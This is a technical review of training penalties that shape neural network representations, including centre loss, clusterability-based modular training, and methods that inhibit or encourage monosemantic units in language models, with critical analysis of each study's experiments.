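The product of two activations is small if either unit barely responds, so moving a prototype away from all the data lowers the overlap penalty. The same move can lower the separation penalty, but at its usual setting that penalty affects only prototypes less than about 0.1 apart. When Alba and López-Rubio increased that range, more prototypes left the data and the error rose to 1.78. Moving a prototype away from the data can't improve the coverage term. They conclude that every penalty that pushes units apart needs another that holds them near the data. Centre loss only pulls activations towards their class centre, so it needs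 cross-entropy to push the classes apart.

The logic of this escape is sound, but the experiments are weak evidence about how it affects performance on a task. Alba and López-Rubio argue that the overlap penalty doesn't harm learning, because networks with and without it fit the data about equally well. With 30 examples, the mean squared error was 0.091 with the penalty and 0.086 without it. But the targets are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a network that always output their average would have an error of about 0.08. So both groups fit the data badly, perhaps because they trained for only 200 epochs. The benefit of coverage is also uncertain. It had the lowest average error at every size, but its advantage over no penalty was never statistically significant.

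Units can also specialise without any penalty. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) studies data that fall into clusters, each with its own rule for predicting the target. In ordinary networks trained on such data, many units each came to respond mainly to inputs from a single cluster. As with neural collapse, researchers need to compare a penalised network with an unpenalised one before they attribute specialised units to the penalty.

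### Transfer to new classes

Centre loss helped with new faces, but most newer evidence, which comes from other kinds of images, is less favourable to tight clusters. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* reports several settings in which networks with more collapse on the training data did worse, both on test images of the same kind and after transfer to another task.

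Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. To test transfer, they trained a small classifier on each layer's activations to recognise classes from four other data sets. Layers with more collapse transferred worse (a correlation of −0.60) but were better at detecting images from unfamiliar classes (0.77). These correlations don't show that collapse is the cause, since deep layers differ from early ones in many other ways.

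Harun and colleagues then tried to get both benefits by treating the layers differently. In the main part of the network, they added nearly the opposite of a clustering penalty:

R = −average of log(distance to the nearest other vector in the batch)

A penalty term pushes neighbouring activation vectors apart, most strongly when they almost coincide. The method rescales every vector to length 1 before measuring distances, so the network can't lower the penalty by making all activations larger. Near the output, a fixed layer instead encourages the activations of each class to collapse into one cluster. The paper reports good results using the earlier layers for transfer and the later ones for detection.

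*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) studies the same tension in a method that trains on similarities between images. One part of the loss pulls images of the same class together. The other pulls together only altered copies of the same image and pushes all other images away, even those of the same class. The best solution for the first part alone puts each class at a single point, while the best solution for the second alone puts all images equally far apart. Lee and colleagues prove that the best solution for every mixture of the two lies on a path between these extremes, if the layer has enough dimensions. In their experiments, transfer improved when they chose a mixture that balanced the spread within classes against the spread between them.

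The difference between faces and other images probably comes from what varies within a class. Lighting, pose and expression vary for every person and don't help to identify a new one, so a face network can discard them. Among objects or animals, differences within a training class may be what separates two new classes. A network that has learned to ignore plumage because it was trained with "bird" as a single class will be poor at telling bird species apart.

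*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) makes a related distinction for networks trained without labels. With only a few labelled examples of each new class, the spread within a class needs to be small only in the directions that separate the classes. Suppose the centres of two new classes are 2 apart, and each class has a standard deviation of 0.1 along the line between them and 1 at right angles to it. The boundary halfway between the centres is ten standard deviations from each, so the classes are easy to tell apart. Yet 99 per cent of the average squared distance from a point to its class centre comes from the spread at right angles to the line, which doesn't make the classes harder to separate. Centre loss would mostly remove that spread, along with any features there that other classes might need.

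## Separating units into groups and branches

Centre loss and the k-means penalty sort inputs into clusters, while other penalties sort a network's units into modules. The units in a module interact mainly with one another, so that people can study each module separately. Many of these penalties act on the weights between units instead of on the activations. In small networks they can separate the modules almost completely, but there is little evidence that the modules then specialise more than parts of an ordinary network do.

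Some architectures have modules by design. *Branch Specialization* defines a branch as a sequence of layers that temporarily has no access to what parallel layers compute. Inception v1, for example, has nine blocks with four branches each. With a penalty, the layer instead starts fully connected, and training pushes the connections between modules towards zero.

### Clusterability, worked by hand

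Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, introduced an "enmeshment loss" for this purpose. They take the weights between two layers, divide the units on both sides into k modules, and compute the share of the total weight that lies inside the modules. Confusingly, a high value of their enmeshment measure means that the modules are *not* enmeshed. A later paper by a partly different team, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, squares the weights and calls the result clusterability:

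C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² where i and j are in the same module) / (sum of all Wᵢⱼ²)

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight from input unit i to output unit j. C is 1 if no weight crosses between modules. For random weights and k modules of equal size, C is about 1/k.

Take a layer with four inputs and four outputs. Module A has the first two of each, and module B has the last two.

| | Output 1 (A) | Output 2 (A) | Output 3 (B) | Output 4 (B) |
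|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 (A) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 (A) | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Input 3 (B) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Input 4 (B) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The squared weights add up to 10 inside each module and 4 between the modules, so C = 20/24, or 0.83. Without the squares, the two weights of 1 and the two of −1 between the modules cancel. The 2024 formula, as printed, therefore gives this layer a perfect score of 12/12 despite these four connections.

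The training loss is the cross-entropy minus λC. Both papers also print a version with a plus sign, presumably by mistake, since adding λC would reward connections between modules. In the example, the gradient pulls the crossing weights towards zero and makes the weights inside the modules larger. Relative to a weight's size, the effect on the crossing weights is five times as strong as the effect on the weights inside the modules. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves C unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the λC part of the loss.

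### How modular ordinary networks are

Golechha and colleagues first looked for modules in networks trained without the loss. Trying every possible division would take far too long, so they used spectral clustering. The algorithm starts from a table of similarities between input and output units. These similarities can be the weights themselves or a measure of how similarly the weights' gradients behave during training. The algorithm rescales the table so that units with large weights don't dominate, then uses a matrix decomposition to give every unit k coordinates. Strongly connected units get similar coordinates, and k-means uses the coordinates to sort the units into modules.

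On CIFAR-10, the best division into two modules had a clusterability of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random weights. Clusterability fell as the number of modules rose. Golechha and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks are highly enmeshed.

That conclusion is plausible, but the measurement has weaknesses. The printed algorithm runs k-means separately on the input and output units and never matches the two sets of groups. If the code doesn't match them either, it could pair each group of inputs with the wrong outputs and miss real modules. Unequal groups, on the other hand, inflate the score. If one module had 72 per cent of the units on each side and the other had 28 per cent, even random weights would score about 0.6.

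Earlier work was somewhat more favourable. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) used a different measure and found that trained networks are often more clusterable than networks with random weights. It also tested a regulariser and a special choice of starting weights, both intended to increase clusterability, and reported little loss of accuracy in fully connected networks.

### Training modules on CIFAR-10

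The main network in both papers by Golechha and colleagues is very small, with one convolutional layer of 16 filters, two fully connected hidden layers of 64 units each, and an output for each of the ten classes. They show the second fully connected layer after clustering. It has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and with four equal modules, only 1,024 of them lie inside a module.

In 2024, Golechha and colleagues trained the network for one epoch, found modules by spectral clustering of the weights, and trained for ten more epochs with the enmeshment loss. Clusterability reached 0.99, and the network performed about as well as the original. In 2025, Golechha and colleagues stopped searching for modules, because starting from spectral clusters gave slightly higher clusterability at first but the advantage disappeared during training. Instead, they divided the units into equal blocks by their arbitrary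 numbering, usually from the first training step.

Arbitrary modules probably work because hidden units are interchangeable at the start of training. No unit has a job yet, so the network can learn whatever arrangement the loss favours. The loss is also very strong. With λ = 20, the value in the list of settings, raising C from 0.25 to 1 lowers the loss by 15, whereas a network that guesses among ten classes has a cross-entropy of only 2.3. (The 2025 text gives λ as 40 but reports similar results for other values.)

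The clustered network was more than 95 per cent accurate on every CIFAR-10 label. This is almost certainly accuracy on the training images, since even the much deeper ResNet20 of Liang and colleagues reached only about 92 per cent on test images. The result therefore shows that a modular network can still fit its training data, but not how well it generalises.

### Which labels depend on which module

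Golechha and colleagues used two tests to find out what each module does. In the first, they set the activations of three modules to zero and kept only the fourth. If the network still recognises trucks, for example, the remaining module is sufficient for recognising them. In the second, they set one module's activations to zero and kept the other three. If the network can no longer recognise trucks, the module set to zero is necessary for recognising them.

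One module was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. Another was sufficient for recognising ships and also helped with airplanes and birds. Golechha and colleagues suggest that these three classes share a pointed front, such as a nose or a beak. A blue background seems at least as likely an explanation, since many such pictures show sea or sky, and the switching test can't distinguish between the two.

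In 2024 they took this as evidence that the loss creates specialised modules, but they had tested only the clustered network. When they ran the same test on an ordinary network for the 2025 paper, its modules specialised in particular labels too. One possible reason is that each class score is a sum over 64 units, and the units that contribute most may fall into the same block by chance.

Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 paper in July 2025, saying in their notice that some of their interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques didn't scale well. They referred readers to the later paper. According to its abstract, clustered models don't show more task specialisation but do form smaller circuits.

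### Smaller circuits

A circuit is the part of a network that does a particular task. Golechha and colleagues removed weights step by step for as long as the network could still recognise a given label, then counted the remaining weights. On CIFAR-10, the circuits in the ordinary network had 61 per cent more weights on average than those in the clustered one, and the difference ranged from 33 to 90 per cent across labels. On MNIST, the average difference was about 38 per cent.

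Smaller circuits are easier to examine, which is a benefit if the result holds up, but the loss may have shrunk them simply by making weights small. The CIFAR-10 network has about 267,000 weights, and each circuit contained less than 1 per cent of them, or fewer than 2,700. In the clustered layer alone, the loss pushes 3,072 weights towards zero, and pruning can remove those with almost no effect on the network. A plain L1 penalty on the weights might shrink the circuits just as much without creating any modules. A network with an equally sparse layer whose small weights are scattered at random would be a useful control, but the 2024 experiments didn't include one.

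### Modules in language models

The 2025 paper extends the loss to transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between words, with small fully connected networks, which process each word's activations separately. For the language models, Golechha and colleagues applied the loss to the weights into and out of these networks.

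The first experiment used a toy problem, adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113. A one-layer transformer solved it completely even when every component was fully clusterable. The loss rearranged the computation, but the transformer appeared to use the same algorithm as an ordinary one.

Next they fine-tuned language models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, on Wikipedia text. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, became highly clusterable within two epochs.

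| Number of modules | Chance level | Before fine-tuning | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Even a C of 0.97 leaves more interaction between modules than it seems to, because C counts squared weights. If the inputs are independent and vary by similar amounts, other modules still contribute 3.4 per cent of the variance in a unit's weighted sum. The standard deviation of their contribution is then almost a fifth of that from the unit's own module, and someone who studied that module alone would miss this outside contribution.

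The switching tests gave little evidence of specialisation. They counted a sample as relying on a module if that module failed when run alone. By this measure, about 30 per cent of samples in the ordinary model relied on all four modules, compared with about 1 per cent in the modular model. But a low count means that modules can replace one another, which is close to the opposite of specialisation. If a sample has a count of one, for example, each of the other three modules can handle it alone. Golechha and colleagues also conclude that single modules in both kinds of model usually can't solve an example alone, which is hard to reconcile with these low counts.

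In their last test, Golechha and colleagues used Gemma-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and a set of chemistry questions. Hardly any module specialised in a category of question, with or without the loss, and the ordinary model performed better than the modular one. They suggest that modules specialise only when the features for a task are concentrated in a few units. The loss may also have hurt performance because a pretrained model's units already have functions, so an arbitrary division can cut connections that the model uses, whereas the CIFAR-10 network's units could develop around the modules from the start.

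### Grouping units by joint activity or by position

The regulariser in *BEAN* (Biologically Enhanced Artificial Neuronal assembly, 2019) groups units through both their activity and their connections. It is based on the neuroscience theory of cell assemblies, in which neurons that often fire together form strong connections and come to work as a group. BEAN similarly encourages units with related connections to become active together. The paper reports that this produces interpretable groups of units for digits, animals and objects, and makes the network sparse without reducing performance. It also reports better generalisation when training examples are extremely scarce.

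The gain with few training examples is plausible, because units that respond alike give a network fewer independent ways to memorise its data. But the evidence comes only from MNIST and CIFAR. Similar activity within a group also doesn't ensure that the group has one meaning, since ten units that all respond to both cats and cars would still form an assembly, even though each unit is polysemantic.

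Topographic losses place the units of a layer on a two-dimensional grid and encourage neighbours to respond alike. One method computes the correlation between each pair of units' activations over many images, and penalises the network if that correlation doesn't fall with distance. This can produce patches of neighbouring units that prefer one category, such as faces, much like those in the visual cortex of primates. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) cites 2024 work by Margalit and colleagues as an example of spatial constraints that lead to clustering and make pictures of a network easier to interpret. The patches make it easier to find units with similar responses, but the loss compares units only with one another, so a patch of units that all respond to both cats and cars satisfies it as well as a patch that responds only to cats.

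Brain-inspired modular training also gives units positions, but it penalises long connections. In an ordinary network, swapping two units in a layer together with their weights changes neither the task loss nor the usual penalties, so nothing favours keeping related units close together. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) removes this symmetry by adding a penalty proportional to the length of each connection. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) summarises the method as a combination of an L1 penalty, the preference for short connections, and swaps of units. The swaps search for a better order of the units, and are done only periodically because they take a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues found visible modules in networks trained on simple tasks, such as computing a formula whose parts can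 be calculated separately. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* extends the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions, and adds a way to detect the modules automatically. Unlike the clusterability loss, a penalty on length doesn't require choosing the number of modules in advance.

### Separate modules can still have mixed units

None of these penalties acts directly on the number of meanings a unit has. Setting the four crossing weights in the small matrix to zero makes its clusterability 1, but output 1 still has a weight of 2 from input 1 and 1 from input 2. If input 1 detects cat eyes and input 2 detects car fronts, output 1 responds to both, just as neuron 4e:55 in Inception v1 responds to cats and cars. Units can also mix meanings within a module that serves a single class. A module for cats could recognise every cat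 while each of its units responded to a mix of eyes, fur and windowsills.

A monosemantic unit can also lower a network's clusterability. For example, a car detector might take input from a wheel detector in one module and a window detector in another. A clusterability loss would discourage such connections between modules, even though they are easy to understand.

Golechha and colleagues argue that modules nevertheless reduce the number of features a layer can hold. A layer with n units has roughly e^(cn) nearly perpendicular directions, where the constant c depends on how much overlap is acceptable. If k separate modules share the units equally, the total is only k × e^(cn/k). For cn = 20, one large layer has about 485 million such directions, while four modules have about 600 in total. Fewer possible features would leave less room for superposition and make the features easier for a sparse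 autoencoder to find.

This holds only if each feature stays within one module, which a clusterable weight matrix doesn't guarantee. Suppose each input unit connects only to its own output unit, with a weight of 1. The matrix has a clusterability of 1 for any division that keeps each pair together, but it passes on every pattern of activation unchanged, so features that overlap across all the modules before this layer overlap in the same way after it. Preventing that would require separation over several layers, or a further penalty on activations that spread over many modules.

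### What classes lose when they can't share features

Separating units over several layers either adds filters or leaves each branch with fewer features, because classes use many of the same early features. Suppose an early layer has 64 filters, and 40 of them detect edges and colours that all classes need. Four fully separate branches would need four copies of those 40 filters, or 160 in total. If the layer kept its 64 filters, each branch would have only 16 and would lack most of the shared features.

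If each class had its own branch, each branch would also have to learn these features mostly from its own class's images. On CIFAR-10, that means 5,000 training images instead of 50,000. The clusterability loss doesn't cause this problem because it doesn't use class labels.

Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that a network divided into modules can compute fewer functions. Their CIFAR-10 experiment hardly tests this limitation, because it divides the network near the end. All four modules use the same 16 convolutional filters, so cars and trucks can share early features even if different modules classify them. The methods that give each class its own filters also act on late layers.

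Removing the weights between modules also lets a layer have more units for the same number of weights. Four modules need only a quarter of the weights of a fully connected layer, so a layer of 128 units in four modules has as many weights as an ordinary layer of 64. The extra units could compensate for the separation by holding copies of shared features. In Inception v1, the branches are separate only within each block. They compute different features in parallel, and the block then joins their outputs, so the next block can use an edge or a wheel feature from any branch.

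## Penalties in language models, and the case for the opposite penalty

Most of the penalties so far push a network towards specialised units, filters or modules. One research group argues for discouraging specialisation in language models, because it sees specialised units as a weakness of small models. A second group disagrees and has tried to encourage specialisation. The two groups measured different properties, so their results conflict less than their conclusions do.

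### Fewer specialised units in larger models

The case for inhibiting monosemantic units comes from Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*. In Pythia language models of different sizes, they switched off a unit that responds to French text. The loss on French text rose sharply in the model with 70 million parameters, and less in the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion. They conclude that larger models depend less on monosemantic units, and hypothesise that having fewer such units is a key reason why larger models perform better. They compare a small network to a pupil who memorises the answers to ten integration problems, and a large one to an adult who has learned to integrate. If their hypothesis is right, inhibiting monosemantic units during training might also improve small models.

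The French experiment only weakly supports this, because redundancy could explain its result, as in the deletion experiments on image classifiers. A larger model probably has more units that respond to French, and all of them could be monosemantic.

To find monosemantic units during training, Wang and colleagues needed a score that doesn't require labelled features. They use

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

where z is the unit's activation for the current input, z̄ is its average activation over past inputs, and S² is the variance. If a unit outputs 1 for 1 per cent of inputs and 0 for the rest, φ is 99 whenever it fires. If it fires for half of all inputs, φ is 1. The score is cheap, since the algorithm only has to keep a running mean and variance for each unit.

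But the score depends on how rarely and strongly a unit fires, not on what makes it fire. A unit that fires for 1 per cent of inputs, half of them about cats and half about cars, also scores 99. The average of φ over all inputs is about 1 for every unit, because the average of (z − z̄)² is the variance. Inhibiting high scores therefore can't lower a unit's average score. It can only spread the unit's variation more evenly over the inputs, which makes its activation less sparse.

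### Reversing the gradient

Wang and colleagues' first method, Reverse Deactivation, changes the gradient instead of adding a penalty. Suppose a unit outputs 7 for cats and 1 on average. The method passes 1 to the next layer instead of 7, so later layers have to recognise the cat from other units. This raises the loss. With an unchanged gradient, the next update might then raise the unit's output from 7 to 8, making it more specialised. Reverse Deactivation flips the gradient's sign, so the update lowers the output to 6. Wang and colleagues prove that this works if the learning rate is small enough and the unit's high output was helping with the task.

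They tested the method mainly in fine-tuning, inhibiting only the unit with the highest score in each batch. The average score of BERT, an older language model, on the GLUE language tests rose from 79.6 to 80.2, and to 80.5 after more tuning. Three sizes of an image classifier gained between 0 and 0.2 points. In a network that forecasts rain from radar images, the average absolute error fell by 0.02 per cent, or by 0.5 per cent after tuning.

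The controls cast doubt on the explanation for these gains. One control made the same substitution but kept the gradient's sign unchanged. As predicted, φ rose slightly, but BERT's average also improved, to 79.8, and the two smaller image classifiers improved almost as much as they did with Reverse Deactivation. Reverse Deactivation lowered φ by only 0.013 per cent per update, compared with 0.003 per cent in ordinary training, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a very low learning rate. So some of the benefit probably comes from hiding a strong unit from later layers, much as dropout does, and not from making units less monosemantic.

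### A penalty during pretraining

If the hypothesis is right, inhibition should matter most in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict the next word. In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) therefore developed L2E, a version for pretraining, and tested it on Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

They first checked φ against sparse probing, a method that uses labelled text to find single units whose output predicts a feature, such as the language of a text. In Pythia models of six sizes, they took the ten units that sparse probing ranked as most monosemantic. These units had much higher values of φ for texts with their own feature than for other texts. Their values were also higher than those of randomly chosen units, except in the smallest model on programming languages. So φ identifies when a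 monosemantic unit fires. The check is a weaker test of φ on polysemantic units that fire rarely, since a randomly chosen unit will seldom be of that kind.

L2E inhibits a fixed share of each layer. To choose that share, Wang and colleagues introduced the false killing rate:

FKR = (inhibited activations for inputs without the unit's main feature) / (all inhibited activations)

A unit's main feature is the one for which its average φ is highest. If a unit's main feature is French and the method inhibits the unit 100 times, five of them on German text, its false killing rate is 5 per cent. In models of every size, the rate on a data set of nine natural languages was lowest when the method inhibited 2 per cent of the layer. The rate also depended heavily on the choice of features. When the method inhibited 1 per cent of the layer in the smallest model, the rate was 5.2 per cent for natural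 languages, 21.8 per cent for types of text and 67 per cent for programming languages.

Wang and colleagues also seem to count every unit once per token (a word or piece of a word) when they refer to "2 per cent of neurons". They count 5,242,880 neurons in one layer of the largest model, which is exactly its 2,560 units times the 2,048 tokens it reads at once. The method then inhibits the most extreme 2 per cent of activation values, which could belong to many different units.

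Sorting millions of values at every step would be slow, so L2E compares each value with a threshold. The threshold rises a little if too many values exceed it and falls if too few do. This adds 1.5 per cent to the training time of the largest model, while the 2024 method added 27 per cent. For each value above the threshold, the loss gains the term

log (z − z̄)²

This is the logarithm of φ without the variance, which Wang and colleagues treat as a constant. They chose the logarithm because very small variances made the gradients unstable. It also makes the push towards the mean proportional to 1 / (z − z̄), so the push is weakest for the most extreme activations. The term's weight in the loss is only 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁹, depending on the model, but the penalty still lowered the score that marks the top 2 per cent in the layers where it was applied, especially in the larger models.

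### Gains at the level of guessing

Wang and colleagues applied the penalty to the two middle layers and trained each model for a tenth of the usual number of steps. They tested the models on three sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge (hard science questions), PIQA (everyday physics) and SciQ (science exams). An appendix gives results for ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions. The prompt contained either no worked examples or five. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

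| Model | Average of three main tests, no examples | Average of three main tests, five examples | ARC-Easy, no examples | ARC-Easy, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | +1.1 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| 410 million | +0.9 | +0.6 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| 2.8 billion | +1.1 | +0.5 | −1.8 | −1.6 |

On the main tests, the penalty helped in nearly every case and on average did better than dropout. But ARC-Challenge is poor evidence. Its questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent, and every model scored below that, so a gain from 17 to 19 per cent doesn't show that a model knows more. On ARC-Easy the models did clearly better than guessing, but the penalty lowered accuracy in five of six cases. If ARC-Easy counted as a fourth test, the average gain of the largest model would shrink to 0.3 points without examples and disappear with five.

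Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because monosemantic units work like memorisation, which helps with easy questions and hinders with hard ones. That would fit their hypothesis, but the simpler reading is that the penalty slightly lowered scores on a test the models could partly do and made no real difference on one they couldn't. The gains on SciQ are more credible. For example, the largest model's score without examples in the prompt rose from 79.1 to 81.5 per cent. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, all the models again scored close to chance, and Wang and colleagues do not attribute the differences there to L2E.

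Their comparison of methods also weakens the general claim. Using Reverse Deactivation in pretraining lowered average accuracy without examples by 16 per cent in the smallest model and by 3.6 per cent in the largest. They argue that the method's assumption fails early in pretraining because a high activation is often a mistake at that stage. Inhibiting monosemantic units thus helped or hurt depending on the method, which makes it hard to attribute either effect to monosemanticity.

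### A reply from preference training

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) dispute the original hypothesis in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, pointing out that the link between monosemanticity and model size is inconsistent even in Pythia. By one measure, the 410-million-parameter model is more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, as the hypothesis predicts, but the 1-billion model is less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. Among GPT-2 models, the 774-million and 1.5-billion versions were more monosemantic than the 355-million version. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, was less monosemantic than all three.

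Their measure multiplies a unit's bias by the length of its vector of incoming weights. In a toy model, this product falls as more features share the same two dimensions, because the unit needs a more negative bias to filter out interference. But such a unit may still respond to only one feature. In the toy decoder of Jermyn and colleagues, the monosemantic units were the ones with negative biases. So the product reflects crowding in the layer's input more than whether a unit responds to several features. L2E's evidence on size uses φ instead and shows a steadier decline, but only within Pythia. Neither side has settled whether larger models have fewer monosemantic units.

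Yan and colleagues consider comparisons between models unreliable anyway, because the models differ in training data and methods. They turned to changes within one model during Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected:

loss = −log σ(β · (r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ is the logarithm of the factor by which the preferred answer's probability has changed since DPO began, r₂ is the same for the rejected answer, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. After DPO, the bias measure rose in the early layers of three GPT-2 models. In Llama 2, whose units have no biases, the activations for different texts became less alike. Yan and colleagues take both changes to mean that preference training makes units more monosemantic.

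### Decorrelation in DPO

They then added a penalty to strengthen this effect:

R = ‖ZZᵀ − I‖²

Each row of Z is the activation vector for one input, rescaled to length 1, and I is the identity matrix. The entries of ZZᵀ are the cosines between pairs of these vectors, so the penalty is the sum of the squared cosines over all pairs of different inputs. It is zero when all the vectors are at right angles to each other. Its weight in the loss is 0.0001, and it acts on one block of the network. Yan and colleagues call the combination DecPO.

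They trained three Llama models on data about toxic language, reframing negative thoughts, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-3.5 judged whether each response met the criteria. The table gives the percentage that did.

| Model and method | Toxicity | Negative thoughts | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, DPO | 44.0 | 45.6 | 11.1 |
| Llama 2 base, DPO with L1 | 50.0 | 47.8 | 13.3 |
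| Llama 2 base, DecPO | 56.0 | 53.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama 2 chat, DPO | 30.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| Llama 2 chat, DPO with L1 | 28.0 | 62.8 | 67.0 |
| Llama 2 chat, DecPO | 43.0 | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 instruct, DPO | 56.0 | 78.3 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3 instruct, DPO with L1 | 58.0 | 83.6 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3 instruct, DecPO | 57.0 | 84.2 | 17.8 |

DecPO beat plain DPO in all nine cases, often by a wide margin, and lost to L1 only once. These gains are much larger than those of L2E, but the tests are also cruder. The judge had to reject responses that hedged excessively, so a chat model that apologized and refused to continue a toxic prompt got no credit. Most of the sycophancy scores are multiples of 1/45, which suggests that the test had only 45 items and that the gain for Llama 3 would be just two answers. Results also depended strongly on which block received the penalty.

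Yan and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the gains that doesn't involve monosemantic units. If one answer is always preferred to another in the training data, DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between r₁ and r₂ without limit, and the model may do so by exploiting some superficial feature of the preferred answers. Activations became more alike again late in DPO training, which Yan and colleagues interpret as overfitting, and DecPO slowed this. A penalty on similar activations could force the model to use more varied features of the text. The mixed results of L1 also fit this explanation, since L1 encourages sparse activation too, yet it did worse than plain DPO in four of the nine cases.

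### What each side measured

DecPO's penalty compares rows of the activation table by measuring how similar two inputs' activation vectors are. As with centre loss, rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the penalty, so it can't distinguish monosemantic units from mixed ones.

Yan and colleagues justify their measure with a linear toy model in which features at right angles lead to activations at right angles, but this also holds after a rotation that mixes the units. They also report that activation varied more across units after DecPO than after DPO, mostly in deeper layers, which suggests that fewer units dominated for each input. Finally, they list the words that the strongest dimensions promote. In the last layer of the model trained on toxicity data, these include "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked". The lists show that late dimensions can be coherent, but there are none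 for a model trained with plain DPO, so they can't show that the penalty caused the coherence.

L2E works on the table one column, or unit, at a time and discourages rare, strong activation. A model could reduce such activation and still give different texts very different activation vectors, so L2E and DecPO could both improve performance without contradicting each other. They are also applied in different phases of training and were evaluated on different tests. Neither set of experiments shows that a change in the number of meanings per unit caused the change in performance.

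The theory and the older evidence both fit L2E's hypothesis, but they don't settle the dispute either. The capacity account predicts that sharing units lowers the loss when features are rare and outnumber the units, but this prediction is only about the minimum of a toy loss. Some image classifiers did better with less class-selective units, though those experiments measured selectivity for classes rather than features.

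### Separate some tokens, merge others

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *SAFR*, try to get the benefits of both kinds of representation. They want important words to have separate representations, so that people can see what a classifier relies on, and related words to share theirs, so that the model can combine them. For each token i in a sentence, they define

Cᵢ = (hᵢ · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (hᵢ · hⱼ)²

where hᵢ is the activation vector at that token's position and the sum runs over all positions, including i. The formula has the same form as the capacity of a feature in the toy model, but it applies to token positions, not to features or single units. A token can have the full capacity of 1 even if its vector uses every unit in the layer, and those units may also respond to entirely different words in other sentences.

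The training loss has two extra terms:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ · average of √(Pᵢ / E) + λ₂ · average of Aᵢⱼ(1 − Iᵢⱼ)

In the first term, Pᵢ is the sum of the squared overlaps between token i's direction and the other tokens' vectors, and E is the length of the vectors. The term averages over all tokens, although it is meant for important ones. To account for importance, an extra layer called VMASK learns to suppress words that don't matter for the task before the penalty applies.

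In the second term, Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, which measures how much the model draws on j when it processes i. Iᵢⱼ is the overlap between the two tokens' attention patterns. The term is large when i attends strongly to j but the two attend to different words, so it encourages linked tokens to attend to the same words.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on a single-layer transformer, trained from scratch to tell positive from negative film reviews, using two datasets, SST-2 (single sentences) and IMDB (full reviews). To measure interpretability, they deleted the 30 per cent of tokens with the highest capacity and recorded how far accuracy fell. A large drop means that capacity identifies the words the model's predictions depend on.

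| Training | SST-2, full text | SST-2, after deletion | IMDB, full text | IMDB, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 70.2% | 66.2% | 80.1% | 76.6% |
| With VMASK, no penalties | 72.6% | 64.4% | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| SAFR | 73.0% | 55.8% | 78.5% | 50.0% |

The penalties changed the model. The IMDB classifier did no better than guessing when the high-capacity tokens were deleted, but it was still 75 per cent accurate when 30 per cent of the tokens were deleted at random. On SST-2, important tokens had an average capacity of 0.57, compared with 0.18 for the others.

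Chang and colleagues claim that prediction didn't get worse. That is true for SST-2, though most of the gain there comes from VMASK alone, but on IMDB accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Weaker penalties avoided that loss. With both λ₁ and λ₂ at 0.01, accuracy on IMDB was 80.3 per cent and the drop after deletion was still 15.7 points, more than four times the ordinary transformer's drop. With λ₁ at 100, the classifier was barely better than chance even on the full text.

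A large drop after deletion could also mean that the classifier is fragile. Relying on a few words makes it easier to explain, but more likely to fail if those words are missing or misleading. The test involves only tokens, so it can't show whether SAFR made any unit less polysemantic.

### Four penalties on children's stories

The essay *Training for Interpretability*, published on Substack without peer review, directly compares several penalties. Its experiments trained a language model with about 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger language models. Each setting had only one training run.

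The essay measures performance by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The essay measures polysemanticity by sorting the contexts that activate a unit into categories of meaning and computing the entropy over those categories. For each method, the table shows the setting the essay discusses in most detail.

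| Method | Perplexity | Change in polysemanticity | Units judged monosemantic by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.8 | – | 25% |
| Penalty on correlation between units | about 21.3 | +15% | 20% |
| Penalty on entropy over contexts | about 20.3 | −20% | 35% |
| L1 | about 22.8 | −5% | – |
| TopK, 10% of units | about 20.5 | −30% | 45% |

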